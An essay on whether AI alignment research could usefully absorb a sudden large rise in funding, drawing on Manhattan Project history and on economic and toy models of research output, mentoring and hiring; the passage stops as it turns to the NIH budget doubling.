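# Whether alignment research can usefully absorb a sudden large increase in funding

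## The question and the Manhattan Project comparison

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Their field is narrower than AI safety, which also covers security, public policy and the prevention of misuse. Some work at the companies that build the largest models, and others at universities and non-profit organisations, many of which depend on philanthropy. Philanthropic funding for the field has grown several-fold since 2024, and many people in it expect far larger sums. People disagree about whether the field could turn such sums into worthwhile research. Some on each side support their view by citing the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs in about three years.

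Alignment research involves several kinds of work. Theorists try to say exactly what it would mean for a trained system to have a goal, and when good behaviour in training should carry over to situations the training never covered. They produce definitions, proofs and arguments. Experimenters work on actual models. They may train a model to behave deceptively and then check whether a safeguard catches it, or they may trace a model's internal calculations to find out which parts produce which behaviour, which is called interpretability. Engineers write and maintain the software that trains models and runs large batches of tests on them. Managers and research leads pick the projects, hire, supervise newcomers and raise money. An experiment on a large model needs nearly all of these people, as well as computing power, so a shortage of one can leave money for the others unspent.

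### Spending money and usefully absorbing it

A field usefully absorbs new money if it turns that money into research that is worth its cost. Spending the money is not enough, since a funder who doubled every salary in alignment research would spend a great deal and might get no additional research. Usefulness here depends on what the added money produces rather than on the field's average quality, so a field can do excellent work and still have little use for another hundred million dollars.

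Researchers and funders usually argue about this by asking whether the field is funding-constrained or talent-constrained. A field is funding-constrained when good people and projects go unfunded, and talent-constrained when money goes unspent for lack of suitable people. To compare the value of money and people, suppose a researcher costs *c* dollars a year, including pay, computing and overheads. The field is talent-constrained if one more suitable researcher would add more than another *c* dollars given to the people already there, and funding-constrained if the money would add more. The constraint may differ between parts of the field. For example, engineers with good proposals may go unfunded in the same year that theory groups can't find anyone suitable to hire.

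Within months, a budget can pay for salaries, computing time, places on training programmes, and the offices, lawyers and administrators that a new organisation needs. Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers take years to develop, however much is spent. Research taste, the ability to judge before the results are in which problems and experiments are worth doing, also takes years. Grantmakers, who find and assess projects for a funder, need much of the same knowledge as the researchers they fund. A large offer can draw such people away from their current jobs, but that helps the new employer more than it helps the field. Some lines of research also take time however many people join them, because each step depends on the one before.

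### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The US Army set up its atomic bomb organisation in August 1942. The project's workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, according to an Army personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was so high that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, turnover averaged 20% a month.

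Very few of these people were scientists. Construction employment peaked in early 1944, and from then on most of the effort went into running the plants. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the peak workforce. Wellerstein remarks that it is barely visible on the Army's own graph. Physicists and chemists also worked at Chicago, Berkeley, Columbia and elsewhere, but even counting them, scientists were a small share of the workforce.

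Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1,889,604,000 through the end of 1945, a figure from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also includes the history's split of costs into "plant" and "operations". The history does not define these terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, and operations means labour, electricity and other running costs. The table groups some of the smaller items.

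| Item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by electromagnets | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, Clinton Laboratories | 183 | 10% | 62% |
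| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | Research outside the main sites | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Overhead and heavy water | Administration; a reserve material for reactors | 64 | 3% | 60% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Official totals differ somewhat. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's short history, puts spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Monthly figures from Hewlett and Anderson, which a reader copied into a comment on Wellerstein's post about the workforce, add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and don't reach $2.2 billion until December 1946. The National Park Service gives a round $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars.

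Los Alamos, the research and development budget line, and Clinton Laboratories (an experimental station at Oak Ridge) together cost $171 million, or 9% of the Manhattan Project's total. The rest went on raw materials, factories and the labour to run them. Apart from computing, most of what alignment research spends money on is of the same kind as that 9%. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The scientific share was still large in absolute terms, at about $2.7 billion in 2023 dollars by the Park Service's conversion.

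The Army's recruitment of scientists bears on the question of talent. The Army found labourers through paid recruiters and the federal employment service. It got scientists by contracting with universities and industrial firms, or by persuading employers to release them. The Manhattan District, the Army command in charge, recorded in its personnel history that scientists often asked for more pay than it thought justified, and that it met their demands because the project could not succeed without them. Staff at research contractors probably got the largest raises on the payroll. Higher pay did help recruit scientists, but universities had trained them before the war.

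### How physics became engineering contracts

The discovery behind the bomb came from a small laboratory in Berlin, where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found just before Christmas 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons struck them. Physicists soon saw that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. By March 1940 American researchers had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. The US government's first funding for this research, in February 1940, was $6,000.

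In early 1941, there was not yet a reason to believe that a usable bomb would be small enough to build. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences that spring and summer gave no assurance that a bomb could be built soon. Then a British committee code-named MAUD, drawing on calculations by the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, in a weapon that existing aircraft could carry and that might be ready in two years. Gosling treats this report as the turning point in the American effort. Large budgets followed within about a year and a half. The theoretical work that led to this funding cost almost nothing, and spending on factories in 1940, however large, would not have been a sensible substitute for it.

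With that estimate, the physicists could break the goal into measurable tasks. They needed a certain mass of uranium-235, or of the artificial element plutonium, at a certain purity. They needed a way to bring two pieces together fast enough (about 3,000 feet per second in the early designs) that stray neutrons would not set off a feeble explosion first. They also needed an experimental reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago did on 2 December 1942.

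The uranium side reduces almost to a division. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, put it this way: the planners had a pair of unknowns, the mass *m* that a bomb needed and the rate *r* at which plants could separate it, and the time to a bomb was roughly

*t* = *m* / *r*.

Y-12's early plans called for 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the ten kilograms MAUD estimated for a bomb would take 100 days. In November 1941, an American committee under Arthur Compton had put the mass needed between 2 and 100 kilograms, which would take between 20 days and nearly three years. The estimate spanned a factor of 50, but planners knew which quantity was uncertain and how it affected the schedule.

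The formula also shows how money could offset a rise in *m* by buying a larger *r*. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates. General Leslie Groves, the engineer in command, responded by authorising an extension that doubled the size of Y-12. Compton's committee had expected to separate enough uranium for $50–100 million, but the three enrichment plants cost about $1 billion.

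Clear specifications also let the Army use people who had no idea what the project was for. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works. Tennessee Eastman operated Y-12, where many of the operators were young women from local high schools, each watching two control panels. A manager could read a dial to tell whether an operator had done the job well. According to Gosling, many workers learned what they had been making only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

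The money still mattered. Britain, Germany and the United States had roughly the same physics, but only the United States paid for the factories and got the bomb. Britain had some of the best theory but could not afford a full programme while fighting for its survival. In Wellerstein's judgment, German physicists were not far behind in their scientific understanding, but Germany never came close to turning it into an industrial programme.

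### Money spent without knowing what would work

The Army paid for design work as well as execution. In May 1942 the scientific leaders considered four ways of making bomb material: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and the plutonium reactor. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards production at once. Gosling describes the project by then as having "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time." That autumn Groves told the Chicago scientists that time was worth more than money, and that they should pursue several reactor designs if no single one stood out.

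The bets had uneven results. The centrifuge had received much of the early funding for separation, and many scientists had thought it was the best hope, but its parts kept failing under vibration and the project cancelled it in November 1942. (The same LessWrong commenter points out that engineers now prefer centrifuges for enrichment; the wartime project lacked one clever design, which its budget did not produce.) Gaseous diffusion depended on a barrier with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch. Builders started work on K-25, the project's most expensive plant, before anyone had made an adequate barrier. At Y-12 the magnet coils shorted out, and Groves shut down the first production line in December 1943.

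Relief came partly from thermal diffusion, which a government committee had judged not worth pursuing in 1940. Philip Abelson went on with it for the Navy, and in April 1944 Oppenheimer brought his experiments to Groves's attention. Abelson's plant had 100 columns. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring one with 2,142 into operation. This plant, S-50, accounted for less than 1% of the project's total cost. In the end the Army combined thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation instead of choosing one, and passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to another.

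Los Alamos had a worse crisis. Its designers had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. But plutonium from a reactor contained a second form, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons would make the pieces melt before they met. Measurements on samples from the Oak Ridge reactor confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. Hanford, on which the government was spending $390 million, would now produce a material that no working bomb design could use.

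The alternative was implosion, which meant surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezing it inward evenly until it reacted. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea as a low-priority project, and the mathematician John von Neumann had improved it considerably on a visit in late 1943, but it still looked like a long shot. In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it, creating one division under Robert Bacher to design the device and another under George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. The implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the laboratory abandoned the gun.

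Money helped this research, which was done under pressure and without a known answer. It paid for a laboratory large enough to change direction and for a side project that turned out to matter. Spare capacity also helped at Hanford. When the first large reactor shut down in September 1944 for reasons nobody there understood, the plant could recover because DuPont had installed many more fuel tubes than the design required, over the objections of some scientists. The shutdown was caused by xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, and the extra tubes provided enough power to overcome it.

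In mid-1944 the project was spending around $100 million a month, but Oppenheimer was still short of physicists. James Conant, one of the project's senior science administrators, responded by sending Los Alamos every scientist whom Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, and the Army added enlisted men with technical skills. Conant was redistributing a fixed supply of physicists, which worked because Chicago had largely completed its main research task by then. A field without a laboratory whose work was nearly done would not have had that option.

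The failures were also easy to detect. Contamination in a sample showed up in measurements, a leaking tank lost its vacuum, and a reactor's power fell. Groves and Oppenheimer did not know which method would work, but they could find out within months which ones did not. Funding several methods in parallel is a much better policy under those conditions than in a field where a wrong approach can keep looking like progress.

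### Hammond's proposal and the objection to it

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called in May 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, first in *Politico* and then at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave the project five functions. It would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would build government data centres disconnected from outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would let academics and other outside scientists study the inner workings of large models. It would also give the government a platform for training models for its own use.

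Much of that is coordination and access, which have little to do with paying more alignment researchers. The case for money rests on work that private firms had no reason to fund. Hammond gave an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, compared with $24 billion in current dollars for the Manhattan Project. He argued that with several billion dollars, a government could train models larger than any company would find profitable and learn years early what they can do. It could also deliberately train models to behave badly, an experiment he thought too risky for a private body, and pay for models that sacrifice performance to be easier to understand. He wanted existing alignment organisations to help set the priorities, or even run the project, so that it did not crowd out their work.

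Hammond's strongest claim about absorbing new funding concerns interpretability. He called its everyday work labour-intensive and said that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still had the computing power to test them thoroughly. If so, data centres would create jobs in the field, and a good part of the new money would turn into research fairly directly.

His own example makes this less certain. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons, the small computing units, of an older model called GPT-2. Only about 1,000 explanations, or 0.3%, accounted for at least 80% of their neuron's behavior, and OpenAI reported that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Hammond noted that individual neurons may not have separate meanings, because models pack several features into one unit. If the neuron is the wrong unit to explain, ten thousand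 more people explaining neurons will not help. Researchers would first have to find the right unit, which would put them closer to the position of the physicists before the MAUD report than to that of Oak Ridge in 1943. This difficulty is general, although the example dates from 2023 and does not reflect any later progress in interpretability.

The main historical objection predates Hammond's essay. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, Martin and Halina argued that the hard science came before the project, which needed very little new nuclear physics. They said the problem was tightly constrained, and that after the test in New Mexico everyone involved knew they had succeeded. They added that the flight of European physicists to the United States had gathered unusual expertise in one country, that only a state at war spends on such a scale, and that fear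 of a German bomb kept everyone working towards the same goal. They concluded that a crash programme in an area whose principles are unknown or in flux would be a much riskier investment.

Their argument was about artificial intelligence in general, and some of it does not transfer to alignment research. They doubted that anyone could build general intelligence without understanding the principles behind it, whereas alignment research takes increasingly capable systems as given and studies how to make them behave. Their observation that no AI programme came near the Manhattan Project's budget is dated. Their first point also overstates the history. Gosling records that when Los Alamos opened in 1943, its staff did not yet know whether plutonium released the secondary neutrons that a chain reaction requires, and all knowledge of fission explosions was theoretical. The project then ran into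 unexpected problems with plutonium-240 and xenon in the summer and autumn of 1944.

A narrower version of the objection still holds after these corrections. The physicists of 1942 lacked many measurements, but they knew which ones they needed, how to make them, and what a finished bomb would do. Alignment research has no agreed counterpart to the Trinity test. A model that behaves well in every experiment may be aligned, or it may behave differently in circumstances nobody tried, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show which is true.

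Chris van Merwijk, who had imagined an alignment project of this kind a year before Hammond proposed his, came to a similar view from inside the field. His scenario had a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. Van Merwijk thought that even very large sums would fail in the intellectual conditions of 2022, because too few top scientists shared an understanding of what the problem was. He also doubted that forty well-funded, highly motivated top scientists could solve it in a few years, since he did not think conceptual progress divides well among many people. In the meantime, he recommended work that clarifies the problem and narrows the possible routes to a solution, so that a large effort could later take it over. When the commenter argued that the theory of the bomb in 1942 was much more advanced than the theory of aligned AI, van Merwijk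 agreed.

His scepticism was an informed guess, and he said the picture might change closer to the finish. It is also compatible with a good deal of spending. Clarifying a problem takes salaries and computing too, and a funder can back several approaches when nobody knows which is right, as the Army did with uranium. Hammond and van Merwijk differ mostly over sequence. Hammond would build the large facilities now and expect understanding to come from using them, while van Merwijk would wait until researchers understood enough to tell a large team what to do.

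### Which parts of the comparison evidence can test

Several of the claims in this argument can be checked against records. If money can raise a research workforce quickly, the records of training programmes should show newcomers going on to produce research at a rate that keeps up with the intake. If alignment is like Los Alamos in 1944, with ample funds and too few physicists, organisations should report posts they cannot fill and supervisors with no time to spare, and should keep reporting them after budgets rise. Grant records can show whether funders with more money found more projects worth backing or gave larger sums to the ones they already knew. Other sciences that received sudden funding increases can show what happens to the quality and quantity of research when there is no war and no single product.

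The claim about specifications can also be tested, though less directly. If alignment research has a clear measure of success, people with less experience, or AI systems, should be able to do it and have their results checked, much as Y-12's managers could give a control panel to a school-leaver. Adding labour should produce more output without answering the research question when the measure is missing or easy to satisfy in the wrong way.

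Other parts of the analogy cannot be tested, because no government has ordered its AI scientists into one programme or spent tens of billions of dollars on alignment. The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Its history shows that a crash budget once bought both factories and research under uncertainty, but not how often such budgets do so.

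## Models of how research grows with people, time and money

The Manhattan Project is a single case, and it can't show what ten times the budget would do in a field whose work divides differently. Alignment researchers, economists and software engineers have each built simple models of how output grows with resources. They disagree about what stops output from growing in proportion to the number of people. Steps may have to follow one another, researchers may repeat each other's work, experienced supervisors may be scarce, or large teams may be hard to coordinate. Most of the numbers in these models are guesses or come from other fields, so the models are more useful for working out what a view implies than for forecasting.

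### Work that takes calendar time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its early work on alignment, offered a toy model of the research needed to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He supposed that this research takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which can also run side by side, but extra people cannot shorten any of them. Soares calls the calendar time such work needs "serial time".

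With 40 people, four take the long pieces and 36 take the rest. Over 25 years those 36 supply exactly 900 person-years, so the whole programme finishes in year 25. With 20 people it takes 50 years, and with ten it takes 100. For *N* people, from four upwards, the time in years is roughly

*T* = max(25, 1,000 / *N*).

In this model, a field of 4,000 people needs 25 years, the same as a field of 40. Within five years, 180 of the 4,000 finish the work that can be divided, while four others continue with the long pieces that can't be. The remaining 3,816 never have anything useful to do. Funding that grows the field from 20 people to 40 therefore saves 25 years, but growing it further to 4,000 saves no more time.

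Soares expected even the divisible work to be less efficient than this. He thought it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. A funder would then pay for 18,000 person-years to get 900 useful ones, and the long pieces that can't be divided would still take 25 years.

Soares built the model to respond to researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. He argued that if AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for a part of alignment research that takes 25 years, even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of research that can be divided among people. His reasoning also applies to any alignment grant that speeds up AI development as a side effect.

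He expects such long pieces because of how other fields developed. He doubts that anyone could have reached Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without someone going away for years to rethink the basic concepts. He also thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation knows enough of the technique to see the problem and is young enough to look for another approach. If alignment has to go through that three times, he argues, five years will not be enough however large the field becomes. He considers theoretical work on minds and optimisation the clearest case of serial work, and the study of how an existing AI system behaves and thinks the clearest case of divisible work, since many people can make observations at once. He places much current alignment research somewhere between the two.

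Two famous breakthroughs don't show how often progress needs years of solitary thought. The 25 years is also a guess, which Soares describes as optimistic. If the serial pieces took only five years each, 184 people could finish the programme in five years, so the field could use more than four times as many people before the extra ones became idle. Soares would be wrong about alignment if several groups, each working on part of a conceptual problem, solved it together within a few years, or if researchers made AI systems dependable without any new concepts. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong question, accepts his premise for the sake of discussion and asks how theorists might divide such work.

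### Duplicated effort

Growth economists use a smoother model, in which every added researcher contributes something, but usually less than the average. It goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had implied that economies with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries did not fit. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the relationship as

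growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research under way, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. At a given state of knowledge, N researchers working at the same time produce new results at a rate proportional to N^λ.

If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers produce ten times the results. If λ is 0.75, they produce about 5.6 times as much, and if λ is 0.5, about 3.2 times. One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's output, whatever the size of the field, or half the average when λ is 0.5. That may still be worth the cost if the average researcher's work is valuable enough, so strong duplication does not by itself mean that a field has too much money.

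Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, reached that conclusion about commercial research. They call duplication the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, as when two people discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race for a patent. In one typical run of their model, the best level of research spending was about 1.7 times what firms would choose when λ was 0.5, and about 2.6 times when λ was 1. Firms spent slightly too much only when λ was 0.25. They underspent mainly because inventors capture only part of their inventions' value. That could be true of alignment research too, since much of its benefit would go to people who don't pay for it, although Jones and Williams calibrated their model to the whole US economy.

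Published estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams derived a lower bound of about 0.5 for US industry. They multiplied a cautious estimate of the return on research spending (30%) by research's share of output (2.2%), and divided by productivity growth (1.25%). They also mention an estimate of about 0.2 by Samuel Kortum, which they distrust partly because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The average was higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

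Erdil and colleagues show why estimates of λ are so unstable. Their best fit for US productivity was 1.33, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. But the standard error was 0.82, and they could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely since 1948 that 67 yearly figures carried about as much information as three. Their estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, was more precise, at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. However, the input was the number of tests run per day rather than the number of people, and developers may run more tests when progress looks promising. Other writers assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how far AI could speed up technological progress, uses 0.75.

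| λ | Where the value comes from | Results from ten times the research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average of published estimates, Sequeira and Neves | 1.6 times |
| 0.39 | Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | Lower bound for US industry, Jones and Williams | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.6 times |
| 1 | No duplication | 10 times |

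Besides duplication, output per researcher can fall because a growing field takes on less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated from earnings data that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, as research's share of the workforce tripled. They attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education, which brought in people who would not previously have qualified. The cause matters to a funder because sharing plans and results reduces duplication but doesn't help a field that has already hired its most suitable people. Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from pay, which would be a poor guide in any field where good people accept lower pay because they care about the work.

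Estimating λ for alignment research would require a measure of the field's progress, and researchers don't agree on one. A rougher check is whether useful results per researcher hold steady as the field grows, and whether groups working separately rarely arrive at the same finding. If both were true, the duplication model would look wrong.

Another problem with treating λ as constant is that it implies a field can advance at any speed if enough people are added, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that effective research effort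 is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools and organisation allow people to use at once. Better simulators, for instance, would raise that limit by letting engineers test more ideas in parallel.

Trammell is mainly concerned with very large numbers of AI systems doing research. He thinks a lack of people and equipment has usually been the bigger constraint historically, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to expand a small field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits him with a milder version of the argument, in which researchers do the most divisible tasks first, so each further increase in their number helps less.

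### The wait for new mentors

Both Soares's model and the duplication model assume that trained researchers are already available. A field that has to train them faces a further delay, because only experienced researchers can supervise newcomers well.

Suppose a field has 200 mentors. Each takes two trainees a year, and a fifth of the trainees become mentors three years later. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual programme. The field then trains 400 people in the first year, of whom 80 become mentors in year three. Before that it has 200 mentors, whatever its budget. Another 80 arrive in each of the next two years, and after that the gains build on one another, since the new mentors take trainees of their own. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors in year *t*, then

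*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + 0.2 × 2 × *M*(*t* − 3),

and growth settles at about 25% a year. The table varies the assumptions.

| Trainees per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Years until they do | Mentors who leave each year | Mentors in year 5 | Mentors in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 | None | 440 | 1,371 |
| 4 | 20% | 3 | None | 680 | 3,810 |
| 4 | 10% | 3 | None | 440 | 1,371 |
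| 2 | 10% | 3 | None | 320 | 646 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | None | 280 | 712 |
| 2 | 20% | 3 | 10% | 312 | 737 |

A tenfold budget in the first year could pay for 4,000 trainees, but the mentors could supervise only 400. On the assumptions in the top row, the number of mentors takes until year 12 to grow tenfold. Doubling the number of trainees per mentor helps a great deal if the same share go on to mentor, but not at all if thinner supervision halves that share. Departures matter nearly as much. If a tenth of mentors leave each year, their number falls to 162 before any trainees qualify, and by year ten the field has about half as many mentors as in the top row. A funder could then do more good by persuading mentors to stay than by paying for more trainees.

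Supervision also takes time away from research. If each trainee took a tenth of a mentor's time, 400 trainees would mean the field lost the work of 40 experienced researchers, and most of that loss would come before the trainees produced much themselves.

The calculation assumes that a field can get mentors only by training them. A field could also hire senior people from neighbouring subjects, who already know how to run a research group and may need months rather than years to learn a new problem. The case for a mentoring delay would be weak if lightly supervised trainees did as well as closely supervised ones, or if training programmes grew several-fold within a year or two without their graduates' work getting worse.

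### Adding people to a late project

The best-known warning against sudden hiring comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need time to learn about the existing work and become productive. Brooks himself called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*.

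The *Brooks's Law* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives a common explanation of the law: the gains from dividing work among *N* programmers grow in proportion to *N*, while the work lost to coordinating them grows in proportion to *N*². Suppose each person contributes one unit of work and each pair of colleagues loses 0.02 units to coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs and produce 9.1 units, fifty form 1,225 pairs and produce 25.5, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs and produce one. These figures are illustrative too, and they assume that everyone has to deal with everyone else, which a sensible manager would avoid.

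Evidence from software projects supports only a weaker version of Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. Bertrand Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, regards the law as little more than a description of bad management and notes that it covers only projects that are already late. He cites Steve McConnell's survey of published studies and cost models, which agree that adding people can shorten a project by no more than about 25%. A project that would normally take twelve months could finish in nine, but not in six, however large its budget. QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, could not tell from its own database whether adding staff makes late projects later. Large teams did not take notably longer than average, and extra people helped somewhat on small projects. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because managers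 may have added staff where they had good reason to expect a benefit.

McConnell's 25% limit suggests that some of the work in a software project has to be done in sequence, even when the task is well understood. The figure is a poor guide to the size of this effect in research, because nobody can estimate how long a new idea would normally take.

Brooks's law also concerns one team building one product. An alignment laboratory that doubled its staff in a year might well have the problem he described. A new group in another city would slow existing groups very little, because they don't have to combine their work. But groups that rarely talk are more likely to duplicate each other's research. A funder who avoids coordination problems by starting many separate groups may therefore lose some of the benefit to a lower λ.

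### How extra money could still help

In Soares's model, one person does each long piece of work and is sure to succeed. Real attempts at conceptual problems often fail, and nobody knows in advance which will work, so it is worth funding several. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten years. Ten independent attempts then have a 65% chance of at least one success, and twenty have an 88% chance.

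The attempts have to be independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that everyone shares a mistaken idea that dooms every attempt, and that each attempt otherwise has a 20% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, but ten attempts succeed only 45% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise the chance above 50%. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently. A funder with a lot of money would therefore do better to support groups that start from different assumptions than to enlarge one of them. Running more attempts in parallel raises the chance that one succeeds but doesn't make any of them faster, so ten 25-year attempts still take 25 years.

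A larger pool of researchers is also more likely to include someone with a rare insight. If one researcher in a thousand could have the insight, a field of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a field of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The 95% figure holds only if the newcomers are as likely to have the insight as the existing researchers. If they were ten times less likely, the chance would rise only to 43%, and each percentage point gained would cost much more.

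The way a field grows therefore matters as well as how much it grows. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, describes the prospect of "finding new Einsteins" among people whom science has missed because China and India were underdeveloped or barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. These people would have been good researchers all along, so recruiting them need not lower average ability in the way Ekerdt and Wu describe. On this view, a grant that lets a talented person enter the field at all is worth more than one that makes the field slightly more attractive to people with other good options.

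Money can also free up the time of researchers who are already trained. Suppose 200 experienced researchers each spend two days a week on fundraising, administration and routine programming. If assistants and engineers took over half of that work, the field would gain the equivalent of 40 full-time experienced researchers within months. This can even speed up serial work. A project that requires 25 years of one person's full-time work will take about 50 if she can give it only half her week. Funding the rest of her time would cut that to 25 years, but more money could not shorten it further.

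### A one-year surge and a ten-year programme

These models are also relevant to how quickly a funder should spend. Erdil and colleagues solve Jones's equation over time and find that total progress depends on the sum of I^λ across the years, where I is each year's research input and progress is measured in units that adjust for ideas becoming harder to find. When λ is below 1, spending a budget unevenly produces less total progress than spending it evenly, because each person produces less in the crowded years.

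Suppose a field has 100 researchers and a donor can pay for another 1,000 researcher-years. The donor could hire 1,000 extra people for one year, or 100 extra people for ten years. The table shows how much more the field would achieve over the decade under each plan than it would without the money.

| λ | 1,000 extra people for one year | 100 extra people for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 15% |
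| 0.5 | 23% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The surge would do better only if λ were above 1. The comparison also favors the surge by assuming that researchers cost the same in both plans. Erdil and colleagues warn that large increases in spending push up prices, so doubling a budget may not double the research effort. A donor who tried to hire ten times a field's workforce in one year would probably pay much more per person.

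The other models make a brief surge look worse. Under the mentoring assumptions, the money would run out two years before the first trainees became mentors. In Soares's model, 1,000 researcher-years are exactly enough to complete the programme if a funder spreads them over 25 years. If the funder uses them all in one year, researchers don't finish any piece of the work, because even the divisible pieces take five years each. A donor who has the whole sum today could still promise it at once and pay it out slowly, so that researchers would know a long project had secure funding.

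The case for spending quickly rests on urgency. Suppose λ is 0.5 and only results from the next three years will be useful. The ten-year plan adds 41% to what the field would have achieved in that time, while the one-year surge adds 77%. Spreading the whole sum evenly over the three years adds 108%, more than either. A short deadline is a good reason to spend faster, but in this model it doesn't justify spending everything in the first year. Hardly any of today's trainees would be supervising others before the deadline, so a donor in a hurry would depend mostly on people who are already trained.

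## What sudden funding did in other sciences

Other sciences have received sudden funding increases, and economists have measured some of the effects that are only assumed in simple models. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government nearly doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the real increase at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using an index of biomedical research costs. That is 11–12% a year, much slower than the several-fold growth of alignment funding since 2024 but faster than the ten-year doubling that its backers in Congress had proposed.

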